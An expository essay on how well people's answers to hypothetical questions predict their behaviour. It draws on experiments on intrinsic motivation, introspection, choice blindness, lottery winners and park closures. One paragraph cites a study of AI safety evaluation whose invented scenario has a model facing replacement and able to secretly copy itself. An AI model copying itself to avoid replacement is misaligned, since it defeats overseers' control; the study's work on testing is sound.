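"Think about this morning, from the alarm to the washing-up. Suppose that from Monday a bakery with bread to spare left a loaf as good as yours on your step every day for two years. Your job and income would stay the same, and you could spend the time you saved however you liked, including asleep. I won't order or cancel anything because of your answer. People often expect to carry on more than they really do, and it would be fine to bake less or to stop. After three months, on how many mornings a week would you bake? How sure are you, from 0 to 10?"

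| Feature of the wording | Support |
|---|---|
| Warning about exaggeration | Many experiments, with a modest average effect |
| Rating of certainty | Many experiments, but the right cutoff varies |
| Reminder that she may stop | A few experiments with mixed results |
| Starting from a real morning | One comparison with real travel choices |
| Statement about what the answer will affect | Theory, with mixed results for wording alone |
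| Quality and source of the bread, how long it lasts, use of the saved time | Reasoning alone |

The reminder is adapted from surveys in which people are repeatedly told that they may choose none of the options. Alemu and Olsen (2018) found that these repeated reminders reduced or removed the bias in how people valued the features of a new food. In another study, adding a single reminder to a warning had no further effect. The opening sentence is modelled on Chiu and Guevara (2019), who based imaginary journeys on ones commuters had really made. Their questions gave values of time that were statistically indistinguishable from those in real choices, while ordinary questions gave values that were too low.

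The details about the bread and the deliveries leave Rosa less to guess. Specifying the saved time matters because she may find baking more attractive than housework but less attractive than sleep.

The promise not to act on her answer removes a reason to lie, but it also removes a reason to answer carefully. An assistant that does intend to act on it has to tell her truthfully what it will do instead of making that promise.

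None of these experiments tested whether adding full details to a question makes it better at predicting whether someone will keep up an activity. The longer question could do worse if Rosa loses track of the details, particularly since warnings may work only when people find the task easy.

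## Experiments on how well people predict themselves and know their reasons

Rosa may not know what she would do, and a better question won't fix that. She may also be wrong about why she bakes, which is a separate problem. Psychologists have studied both problems, usually by comparing what people say about themselves with what they do in a laboratory.

### Taking a reward away

In the laboratory test that most resembles free bread, researchers remove one reason for doing an activity and measure whether people continue. Edward Deci introduced it in 1971. Twenty-four students each spent three sessions on Soma, a puzzle whose pieces fit together into many shapes. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed, while the rest were never paid. Partway through every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes and told the students they could do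 whatever they liked, including read the magazines on the table. An observer behind a one-way mirror timed how long they worked on the puzzle.

Nobody earned money in the third session. The students who had earned money earlier spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the puzzle than in the first session, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. Deci took this as a sign that the money had weakened the paid students' intrinsic motivation, their wish to do the puzzle for its own sake. Each group had only 12 students, so chance could have produced the difference.

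Many later experiments used the same test, and many also asked people to rate how interesting or enjoyable the activity was. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies, and *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) pooled 142 experiments. The table shows the effect of a reward, in standard deviations, measured once the reward was no longer available.

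| What the reward depended on | Free-choice time (1999) | Rated interest (1999) | Free-choice time (2023) | Rated interest (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 | −0.48 | no clear effect |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | no clear effect | −0.24 | +0.11 |

If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that about 66% of people who never got a reward spend more free time on the task than the average person who did. For an effect of −0.15 on ratings, the corresponding figure is 56%, so the change is much smaller in ratings than in time spent. When the reward depended on doing well, people in Lehtivuori's data did less of the task afterwards but rated it as slightly more interesting.

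The ratings may have been accurate, because someone can find a puzzle interesting and still have had enough of it. They also weren't predictions, though Deci could have asked his students beforehand whether they would keep going once he stopped paying them. That would have been much closer to asking Rosa about free bread.

Free-choice time is an imperfect measure of intrinsic motivation because people sometimes persist in order to prove themselves, as Ryan, Koestner and Deci reported in 1991. When the researchers had led students to see a puzzle as a test of ability and had not told them they were doing well, the time students spent on it did not predict how interesting they said it was. The free-choice test therefore has the same limit as free bread, because it measures the pleasure of the activity plus any other benefit the experimenter has failed to remove.

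Researchers have also argued about whether the effect is real. Cameron and Pierce concluded in 1994 that it was minimal. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called that analysis seriously flawed. In a later analysis with a colleague, Cameron and Pierce again concluded that rewards are generally harmless, but found that people spent less free-choice time on interesting tasks when the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. The remaining disagreement is largely about how common those conditions are outside the laboratory. In the workplace studies that Lehtivuori pooled, rewards had no overall association with how motivated people said they were.

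These results suggest that an observer could buy bread for Rosa and probably not reduce her enjoyment of baking. The deliveries would not depend on whether she bakes, and Lehtivuori found no clear effect on free-choice time from rewards given regardless of what people did. Paying Rosa for each loaf and then stopping would be a worse test, because the payments might reduce the enjoyment the observer wants to measure.

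### When behaviour changes and the answers do not

Ratings of pain, like ratings of interest, can miss changes in behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments that changed people's motives and recorded both their behaviour and their answers. In one, by Zimbardo and colleagues, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some heard that the research was very important, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The people given the weaker reason learned better the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

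In most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the manipulation changed what people did but had no significant effect on what they said about their feelings or motives. Two studies reported correlations of about zero between the answers and the behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other researchers, and three who still had the data supplied correlations that were also close to zero. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the rest had not published their correlations because they were just as low. Many of the experiments were small, but the five known correlations are consistent.

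People may also fail to notice that their views have changed. Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards the position they had defended, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. An observer should therefore write down Rosa's answer before the bread arrives, because after three months of deliveries Rosa may sincerely say that she never much cared for baking.

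### Giving reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's better-known claim is that people explain their own behaviour by choosing a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the process that produced it. On this account, people are often right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In their most famous study, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it.

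In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were chosen to influence later answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make people more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but their reports matched the real influence badly. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for one word the number of people who reported an effect was more than twice the number who had probably experienced it.

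Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most then found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

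These studies have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that most of the influences they expected to matter didn't. Their results also describe groups better than individuals. If learning a word pair raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may be the true explanation.

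Critics have complained that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also thought that one related experiment had used the wrong statistical test, and a reanalysis of it found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that she chose the last pair because it felt smoothest, but she could not discover by introspection that it felt smoothest because it came last.

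Rosa's motives are more obvious than the position of a pair of stockings, and Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If Rosa bakes for the bread, she will probably say so. But she may also say so if she bakes for another reason, because bread is the first reason anyone would think of. The quiet of the kitchen at six in the morning is a less obvious reason, so she could easily overlook it. Her explanation is still useful for choosing what to change next. If she mentions her neighbour, the observer can ask whether she would still bake if the neighbour moved away.

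### Explaining a choice that the person did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group was wrong about its reasons, but usually not which people were wrong. Petter Johansson and colleagues found a way to do that in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph, except on three of the 15 trials, when the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other one. On some trials the experimenter also asked people to explain their choice.

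Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others often explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) then compared the wording of explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs and found very few differences.

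The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and moral opinions. In 2010 the same group asked supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a later experiment the researchers reversed people's answers to survey questions about moral issues, and 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

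Choice blindness is strong evidence that people can convincingly explain a preference they never had, but weaker evidence about how often their ordinary explanations are wrong. When nobody switched the jars, someone who said they chose a jam for its tartness may have been right. Many of the choices were between things people hardly cared about, and participants had little reason to suspect a trick. Rosa would probably object if an observer told her she had said she hated baking.

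### Predicting and explaining are different skills

Rosa could predict her behaviour correctly but explain it wrongly. Suppose she kept baking last summer, when her sister was staying and brought home good bread every day. From that, she can reasonably say that she would keep baking if bread were free, even if she thinks she bakes because she loves kneading and the real reason is the quiet. She could also know exactly why she bakes and still predict wrongly, because she doesn't know how tired she will be in December.

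The question "Would you still bake?" requires only a prediction from Rosa. The observer infers her reasons from her answer instead of relying on her account of them, which avoids some of the problem that Nisbett and Wilson describe. But if Rosa has never had free bread, she may base her prediction on her own theory of why she bakes, in which case any mistake about her reasons carries over into the prediction.

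In a series of studies on bystanders, Latané and Darley found that people misjudged both what had influenced them and what they would do. People were less likely to help someone in distress, such as a stranger who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure in the next room, when more witnesses were present. Participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them, however the researchers phrased the question. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to a separate group and asked what they would do themselves, alone or with others present. This group also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

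In effect, those people were asked whether they would still help if others could hear, and they answered wrongly. Comparing two predictions can cancel a general tendency to exaggerate, but it would not have corrected this error, because people predicted the same behaviour in both situations. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people may have strong motives for denying that something so trivial affects whether they help. Rosa may have less motive for a similar denial, because sleeping in is less shameful than failing to help.

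Johansson and colleagues found a similar failure when they described a choice-blindness experiment to their participants and asked whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had just failed to notice any, 84% said that they would. Having been in that situation didn't help them, because they didn't know that they had failed.

Asking people to explain themselves can make their predictions worse. In experiments that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1984, people rated some puzzles and then played with them. The ratings were less closely related to the amount of play among people who had first analysed why they liked or disliked the puzzles. Thinking about reasons may draw people's attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. An observer who wants both answers should therefore ask Rosa what she would do before asking her why.

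### Imagined and real moral choices

Predictions are especially doubtful when one answer sounds better than another. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people £20 and let them decide how much to give up to spare a stranger electric shocks. The more money they kept, the stronger the shocks they believed the stranger would receive. The experimenters could multiply the money they kept by up to ten, for a maximum of £200. People who only imagined the decision were much less willing to let the stranger suffer for money than people who faced it.

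In a second study, the experimenters added details to the imaginary version in stages. As the description came closer to the real situation, including what the person stood to gain, people's answers came closer to real behaviour. FeldmanHall and colleagues concluded that people who get a bare description fill in the rest themselves and tend to leave out the temptation. This is some support for giving Rosa a detailed question, although she would be predicting months of baking every morning rather than a decision about shocks that takes a few minutes.

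Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a related argument about software. Developers often test a language model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. In one invented example, the question states that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. An agent built on the same model might have to infer this from an email buried among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and it would have many possible actions instead of a choice between yes and no. They accept that their evidence is preliminary. The same contrast applies to Rosa. A question about free bread makes her think about bread, but on a real morning her attention is divided between the loaf on the step, the alarm and her daughter's school bag.

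Real behaviour isn't always less admirable than imagined behaviour. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a real version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to harm one person to save several. Participants watched a machine that was about to shock five mice. Pressing a button would shock a single mouse in another cage instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. Of the 192 people who faced the machine, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of 83 others who only read about it and said they would. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

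Before seeing the mice, the 192 people answered standard trolley problems about human victims. Their answers did not predict who pressed the button, but were related to how people felt about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that this overlooked some of the experiment's evidence, and that trolley problems are designed to study how people think about moral questions, not to predict what they will do. The answers about humans also weren't predictions about the mice, since someone who won't sacrifice a person may be quite willing to shock a mouse. One group answered the question about mice and another faced the mice, so the experiment shows a gap between the groups but not how many individuals would have predicted their own choice wrongly.

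The gap between the groups is also almost small enough to arise without any errors of self-knowledge. By Manski's reasoning about intentions, if 66% of people say yes, between 33% and 83% may act even when everyone judges their own chances perfectly. The observed 84% is just outside that range. To get that close with perfect self-knowledge, everyone who said yes would have to be certain to press and everyone who said no close to undecided, so some misjudgement is likely. But the result is much weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the failure to predict individuals suggests.

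### Asking can change what people do

The most direct check on Rosa's answer would be to ask her and then deliver the bread, but asking her may change what she does. People who have predicted that they will do something become more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect.

Steven Sherman showed in 1980 that asking people to predict their behavior can change it. When a caller asked people to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity, about 4% agreed. Sherman asked another group to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and about 48% said yes. When the request came a few days later, 31% of this second group agreed. The predicted rate was twelve times the rate in the first group, but only about one and a half times the rate at which the second group actually agreed. Someone who studied only the second group would have concluded that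 people predict themselves fairly well.

The usual effect is much smaller. Wood and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 tests of how asking people about their intentions or future behaviour affects what they do, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomised trials about health and found 0.09. If half of home bakers would keep baking after free bread arrived, asking them first would raise the share to about 60% on the larger estimate and 54% on the smaller one.

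Explanations may have a similar influence. In a later choice-blindness experiment, people who had accepted the wrong photograph as their choice were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. If Rosa tells the observer at length how much she loves kneading, she may come to love it a little more.

An observer with many bakers can measure the effect of asking by questioning a random half of them before delivering bread to everyone. If the two halves then bake equally often, the question made little difference on average. An observer can't make this comparison with Rosa alone. If she says she would still bake and then does, she may have predicted correctly, or she may be getting up at six partly because she said she would. In the second case, baking also lets her stay consistent with what she said, so her persistence is slightly weaker evidence that she enjoys baking for itself.

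## The lottery question and what winners did

The question about free bread has a well-known counterpart about paid work: would you go on working if you no longer needed the money? Researchers have asked national samples this since 1955, usually by having people imagine winning a lottery. Because some people do win lotteries, this is one of the few hypothetical questions about motives where we can compare the answers with what people do after a real change of the same size.

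### Answers since 1955

Surveys word the lottery question differently, so people imagine different changes. *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working* (Harpaz, 2002) describes a version that asked Israeli workers to suppose there were "no financial reasons to carry on working". About 90% of two representative samples, from 1981 and 1993, said they would continue. The General Social Survey, a national survey run from the University of Chicago, asks Americans to imagine having "enough money to live as comfortably as you would like" for the rest of their lives. According to Brookings' *Money alone doesn't buy happiness, work does*, 70% say they would still work. The polling company Gallup asks what people would do if they "won 10 million dollars in the lottery".

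Harpaz's wording removes a reason to work without making the respondent rich. The American wordings remove that reason and also make the respondent rich, so fewer Americans would probably say they would keep working. Israelis and Americans may also differ for other reasons.

In the first American survey, by Morse and Weiss in 1955, about 80% said they would continue working. *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011), which quotes a journalist's summary of the research, gives about 72% for around 1980. Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich later extended the series to 2006 and found a gradual decline until 1994. The latest figure in the summary is 66%.

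In three Gallup polls between 1997 and 2005, 39% to 44% of workers said they would stop working. Lyons's *$10 Million Question* describes one of these polls, in which 55% said they would continue. By August 2013, when Gallup (2013) interviewed 1,039 workers, the share who would stop had fallen to 31%, and two-thirds said they would continue. Gallup suggests several possible reasons, including the 2008 recession and a growing awareness that tax and instalments make $10 million smaller than it sounds. *Core Attitudes About Work Have Shifted* (2022), by the market-research firm The Freedonia Group, reports a small shift back toward stopping since 2020.

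In *Economically Forced to Work*, Paulsen (2008) reviewed 22 surveys from 1955 to 2005 and argued that researchers have made too much of people saying they would go on working. Many of these people mean that they would work in a different job. A cashier who would quit to open a bakery, for example, wants to work but does her current job for the money. In Gallup's 2013 poll, about two-thirds of those who would have gone on working would have stayed in their present job, which is fewer than half of all the workers interviewed.

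### What winners report

Most surveys of real winners find that a large majority are still working. H. R. Kaplan surveyed 576 American winners in the 1980s and found that 11% had stopped working. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, wrote to winners in Ohio and Iowa. Of the 117 who sent usable replies, 100 had kept working, although the average prize was $3.63 million before tax. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners had quit.

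Marx and Peeters (2008), in *An unconditional basic income and labor supply*, studied a Belgian game called Win for Life, which paid winners €1,000 a month, untaxed, for life. They found 66 households in which someone was working at the time of the win. In five of these households, one person had stopped working by the time of the survey, but the researchers could link only one of these cases to the prize, that of a nurse who wanted more time with her children. In four other households, someone had cut their hours because of the prize.

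British survey results differ. Oxford Economics studied the roughly 3,000 people who had become millionaires through the National Lottery since 1994. Clark (2012) reports in *New house, Audi, Jacuzzi (then back to work)* that 59% gave up work straight away and 19% carried on. The rest presumably include people who had no job to give up.

| Winners | Prize | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 1978 | about $50,000 | about 25% |
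| Kaplan, 1978 | $1 million | nearly 80% |
| Kaplan, 1980s | under $50,000 | none |
| Kaplan, 1980s | $1 million or more | 25% |
| Arvey and colleagues | average $3.63 million | 14.5% |
| Furaker and Hedenus | various | under 12% |
| Marx and Peeters | €1,000 a month for life | one person in 5 of 66 households |
| British millionaires, 2012 | £1 million or more | 59% at once |

### Harpaz's comparison

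Harpaz compared the 90% of Israelis who said they would continue working with Kaplan's finding that 11% of lottery winners had stopped, and with an early version of Arvey and colleagues' result. He concluded that the lottery question may accurately predict how people would behave.

The figures look alike, but they compare Israelis' answers with what American winners did. When Americans answered the question, between a fifth and almost half said they would stop working, depending on the year and the wording. Only 11% to 15% of the American winners in those two surveys had stopped. If this were a fair comparison, it would show that Americans greatly underestimate how attached they are to work.

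The comparison is unfair because the people who answered the question were imagining far more money than most winners receive. Only 139 of Kaplan's 576 winners had won $1 million or more, and prizes in Arvey and colleagues' sample started at $23,000. Someone who wins $23,000 and keeps working hasn't shown what she would do if she didn't need her wages. The average prize obscures these differences in winnings. People who kept working had won an average of $2.59 million, which implies that the 17 who stopped had won an average of nearly $10 million.

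Surveys of millionaire winners also disagree. A quarter of them stopped working in Kaplan's later survey, but nearly 80% did in his earlier one. In Britain, the 2012 study found that 59% had stopped at once, whereas The Independent's *Lottery millionaires find there's no place like work* describes an earlier survey by the lottery's operator in which 51% of jackpot winners were working. Timing may explain some of the difference. Luke Pittard won £1.3 million in 2006, bought a house, paid for his wedding and then went back to his old job at McDonald's. He would count as having stopped in one survey and as working in another. Because the results vary so much, a researcher could find a winner survey to match almost any answer to the lottery question.

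The results also depend on who replied. Only 16% of the winners who received Arvey and colleagues' questionnaire returned it, and 14.5% of those had stopped working. If 40% of the others had stopped, the share among all recipients would be about 36%. The researchers checked for this bias by comparing people who answered the first mailing with those who answered only the second, assuming that late repliers resemble people who never reply. Only one of 56 comparisons showed a clear difference, which could easily be chance. But it showed that late repliers were less satisfied with their jobs, and dissatisfied winners were more likely to quit.

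Lottery players may also differ from the people pollsters interview. They might need money more or enjoy risk more. Arvey and colleagues raised this possibility but had too little data to test it. Kaplan disputed the idea that ticket buyers are very unusual.

### Still working, but less

Under the question "Would you stop or continue?", someone who drops to two days a week counts as continuing. In Furaker and Hedenus's survey, about 24% of winners had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16% had shortened their hours. Only 62% had neither quit nor done either of these things. According to later summaries of the survey, the leave usually lasted less than a month, and people who shortened their hours cut them by fewer than ten a week on average.

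Among Arvey and colleagues' winners, 63% stayed full-time with the same employer, about 14% went part-time, some of them with a new employer, and 10% started a business. In the earlier British survey, 22% of jackpot winners were in the same job, 22% had changed jobs and 7% were in new businesses. These winners reported what they did, but answers to the lottery question don't include the same detail, so nobody can tell whether people are better at predicting that they would quit or that they would cut their hours.

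### Studies that use the draw itself

Economists have avoided most of these problems by comparing people who won large lottery prizes with people who won small ones. Chance decides who wins which, so researchers can compare the two groups as they would in an experiment. Researchers who take earnings from official records also don't have to rely on winners' replies or memories.

In an early study of this kind, *Estimating the Effects of Unearned Income on Labor Supply*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (1999) compared winners of large and small lottery prizes in Massachusetts. The lottery paid most of these prizes in yearly instalments. They asked winners for permission to see the earnings in their Social Security records, and found that winners earned about $11 less for each extra $100 of unearned income. The study still relied on winners to reply and consent.

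In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched Swedish lottery players to population registers instead of relying on people's replies. They sorted players into groups within which only chance determined the amount won. One group consisted of 1,509 people who had each won exactly one prize in the same draw of a savings-account lottery in December 1990. The full sample had about 247,000 observations, including almost 1,500 prizes of more than 1 million kronor (about $140,000).

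A prize of 1 million kronor reduced the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points over the next five years. It also reduced weekly hours by 1.3, or 4% of an average week, and annual earnings by about 5.5%. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. By the researchers' rough calculation, people leaving work accounted for only about 40% of the fall in earnings, so a survey that counted only those who quit would have missed most of the response.

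*Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, 2015) linked subscribers to the Dutch State Lottery with records of their jobs from 2005 to 2008. A prize of €100,000 lowered annual earnings by about €1,100 after one year and almost €1,800 after three, mainly among young single people without children. It had no clear effect on whether people worked, so asking them whether they would go on working would have missed the whole reduction. Since 2000, Dutch workers have had a legal right to ask for shorter hours in their current job, and employers can refuse only if the change would conflict with the interests of the business. Where people can't reduce their hours, a worker who wants one more free day may have to choose between staying and quitting. How many people go on working after a win therefore depends on employment law as well as on how much they like their jobs.

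American winners cut their earnings more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow people who won state lotteries from 1999 to 2016. It compared each winner's earnings before and after the win, with later winners as a comparison group. Each extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's annual earnings by about $2.30, with a reduction of $1.30 for the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 for the richest.

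Golosov and colleagues also spread each prize over the years in which the household would use it. By this measure, a household that gains $10,000 a year earns about $5,000 less, pays about $1,000 less in tax on its earnings and spends about $6,000 more. They argue that earlier American studies found much smaller effects because those studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated how much people had won. When measured the same way, the American results agree, but winners in Sweden and the Netherlands still respond noticeably less than American winners.

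*How much cash would it take for you to quit your job?* (Keynes, 2024) reports that in the American study, every $100,000 of extra wealth reduces the chance of being in work by just under 4 percentage points. Poorer winners tend to quit, while richer ones tend to keep their jobs but work less.

### When a prize replaces a salary

These averages describe extra money, but the lottery question is about having no need to earn any. The Swedish results allow a rough estimate of how many people would stop working in that case. The average winner was about 16 years from retirement, and Cesarini and colleagues assume after-tax pay of 147,000 kronor a year. Ignoring interest and pay rises, a prize of about 2.4 million kronor would replace that pay until retirement. The researchers found little sign that larger prizes have disproportionate effects, so a prize of that size should reduce the share in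 work by roughly 5 percentage points. On these figures, most Swedes who received their remaining salary in one payment would keep working, as most people say they would in answer to the lottery question.

The same arithmetic doesn't work for the United States. Multiplying the effect of $100,000 by ten implies that a $1 million prize would cut the share of winners working by nearly 40 percentage points, but only a quarter of the millionaires in Kaplan's later survey said they had stopped. Either each extra dollar matters less as prizes grow, or his survey missed many people who had quit. Depending on which is true, the 31% to 44% who told Gallup they expect to stop could overstate or understate how many would.

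A fairer test would ask about the same sum that people receive. In a working paper that Keynes describes, Europeans said what they would do with a windfall of between €5,000 and €100,000. Below about €25,000, they said they would carry on as before. For larger sums, their stated likelihood of working fell by an average of 3 percentage points. That is close to the American result for $100,000 but larger than the effect among European winners. The Swedish estimate implies a fall of about one point for a prize in the middle of that range, and the Dutch study found none. Still, all these effects are small, and people correctly predicted that a windfall of this size would make little difference. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva, whom Keynes quotes, thinks such answers are most reliable when the imagined situation is "very close to daily lives". A €5,000 windfall is closer to daily life than a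 $10 million one.

### Incomes that come every month

A lottery prize usually arrives all at once, and it comes to one person while everyone else's life stays the same. Supporters and opponents of a basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether or not they work, want to know how people would respond to a smaller, more reliable income. Between 1968 and 1980, researchers in the United States and Canada ran five experiments with a negative income tax, a similar scheme that tops up low incomes. Marx and Peeters note that scholars never reached a clear consensus on the main results.

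Such trials are real changes, but they do not permanently remove the need to work. Someone who will receive payments for only three years may keep a job she dislikes because she will need it afterwards, or she may take a long break while she can afford one. A temporary trial can therefore overstate or understate the effect of a permanent income. Marx and Peeters chose Win for Life partly because its payments last for life. But €1,000 a month with no adjustment for inflation would support few people in comfort, and for a couple it could be worth less than a basic income paid to both.

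The people in a trial matter as much as its length. A trial in Stockton, California, led to headlines saying that people work more when they have a guaranteed income. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* attributes the increase largely to the study's design, because people who receive small grants when they are working very little usually go on to work more. Participants without jobs also can't show whether a grant would lead people to quit. To compare a trial with the lottery question, a researcher would need participants who have jobs, payments large enough to live on, and a record of what the participants predicted they would do before the first payment.

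### Matching percentages and matching people

Even a perfect match between a poll and a winner survey would reveal little about how accurate individual predictions were. Suppose 85 of 100 workers say they would continue working, all 100 then win enough to retire on, and 85 do continue. The 15 who stop may be the same 15 who said they would, or they may all have said they would continue, in which case 30 of the 100 predictions are wrong, including those of everyone who said they would stop. If the answers had nothing to do with what people did, about 75 of the predictions would still come true, because most people say they would continue and most people continue.

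A correct total may be enough for an employer or government that wants to know how many people would leave, but it wouldn't help an observer tell whether a particular person works for the money.

The winner surveys did not record what winners had predicted before they won, so they cannot be used to compare people's predictions with their later decisions. Recording those predictions would mean questioning enormous numbers of ticket holders to include the few who later win a fortune. Some indirect evidence comes from studies of work centrality, psychologists' term for how important work is in a person's life. They measure it with statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work." In seven countries, people with higher scores were somewhat more likely to say they would go on working after a win. Arvey and colleagues found that winners with higher scores were also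 less likely to have stopped working, especially among those who had won the most. Answers to the lottery question and real decisions therefore seem to share a cause, though a weak one. Prize size explained about 15% of the variation in who stopped, and work centrality a further 5%. They also measured centrality after the win, sometimes years later, so some people may have decided that work mattered less to them because they had given it up.

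### Why winners stay

If winners keep working when they can afford to stop, money was not their only reason, but the work may still be a means to something else, as with Rosa's baking. Arvey and colleagues contrast an instrumental view of work, as a source of income and security, with an intrinsic view, as a source of identity, self-esteem, status and a sense of accomplishment. Their intrinsic category covers much more than work as a terminal goal. A manager who stays because people return her calls is using her job as a means to status, and would presumably leave if she could keep the status without the job.

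A lottery prize can even be the reason someone stays in a job. In an example from Marx and Peeters, the prize money lets a winner keep a rewarding job that pays too little. In a survey, she looks like someone the money did not affect.

The British winners who returned to work, or never left, gave different reasons. Adrian Bayford was back in his music shop a week after he and his wife won £148 million, because he wanted to "get back to normality". Eloise Hutchinson, who was 19 and had two jobs when she won £1.3 million, said she didn't want things to change too much. Luke Pittard said he had loved working at McDonald's. All three would count as a yes to the lottery question, but only Pittard's reason suggests that he may have wanted the work itself. But he may have loved the people he worked with rather than the work, and a question about money could not have shown which. It would have been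 more useful to ask him whether he would go back if all his old workmates had left.

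## Other imagined changes that later happened

Nobody asked lottery winners beforehand what they would do, but researchers did ask people about some less dramatic changes, such as part of a park closing or a hurricane approaching. After the change happened, they found out what the same people had done. Economists call the predictions contingent behaviour because they depend on a condition that may not come about.

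The same people should answer the question and experience the change, because otherwise a researcher can compare only group averages. The real change should also match the one in the question, and it helps to know what people would have done without the change. Few studies meet all these requirements, partly because many changes take years and following people costs money. Whitehead (2003), in *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior*, knew of only two earlier studies that had compared such predictions with the same people's later behaviour, both about outdoor recreation.

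### Climbers at Hueco Tanks

One of the two took place at Hueco Tanks, a state park outside El Paso, Texas. Climbers go there to climb rocks up to about 25 feet high without ropes, which is called bouldering. By 1997 the park's managers thought visitors were damaging the site, including its rock art, and proposed restricting access gradually.

In the spring of 1998, Cavlovic, Berrens and colleagues surveyed climbers who had visited the park (*Testing the Validity of Contingent Behavior Trip Responses*, 2001). They asked how many trips each climber had made, and how many more or fewer they would make next season if the managers closed West Mountain, one of four climbing areas. They then asked the same question about closing both West Mountain and East Mountain. On 1 September the managers closed three of the four areas to open access. The following April, the researchers wrote to the same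 climbers and asked how many trips they had made in the past twelve months.

The climbers had made an average of 5.5 trips before the closure. They predicted they would make 5.2 if West Mountain closed and 3.9, a fall of 30%, if both mountains closed. They actually made 1.3, a fall of 76%. When imagining the larger closure, 42% said they would not come at all, but 83% stayed away after the real one.

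These figures are not a fair test of the climbers' self-knowledge, because the real policy was stricter than either imagined one. The managers closed a third area, which nobody had asked the climbers about. They also limited the remaining area to 50 visitors, told people to book ahead and required everyone to attend an orientation session. Visitors could enter the other areas only with a ranger, for two hours.

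A rough adjustment for the third area's closure leaves most of the gap between predicted and actual trips. Between the first imagined closure and the second, the predicted average fell by about 0.3 trips for every 100 boulder routes lost. At that rate, the third closure would have lowered the average to about 3.2 trips, still more than twice the actual figure. The limit on visitors probably explains little of the difference, since the area reached it on only 40 of 259 days. Booking and orientation may have discouraged people even when there was room.

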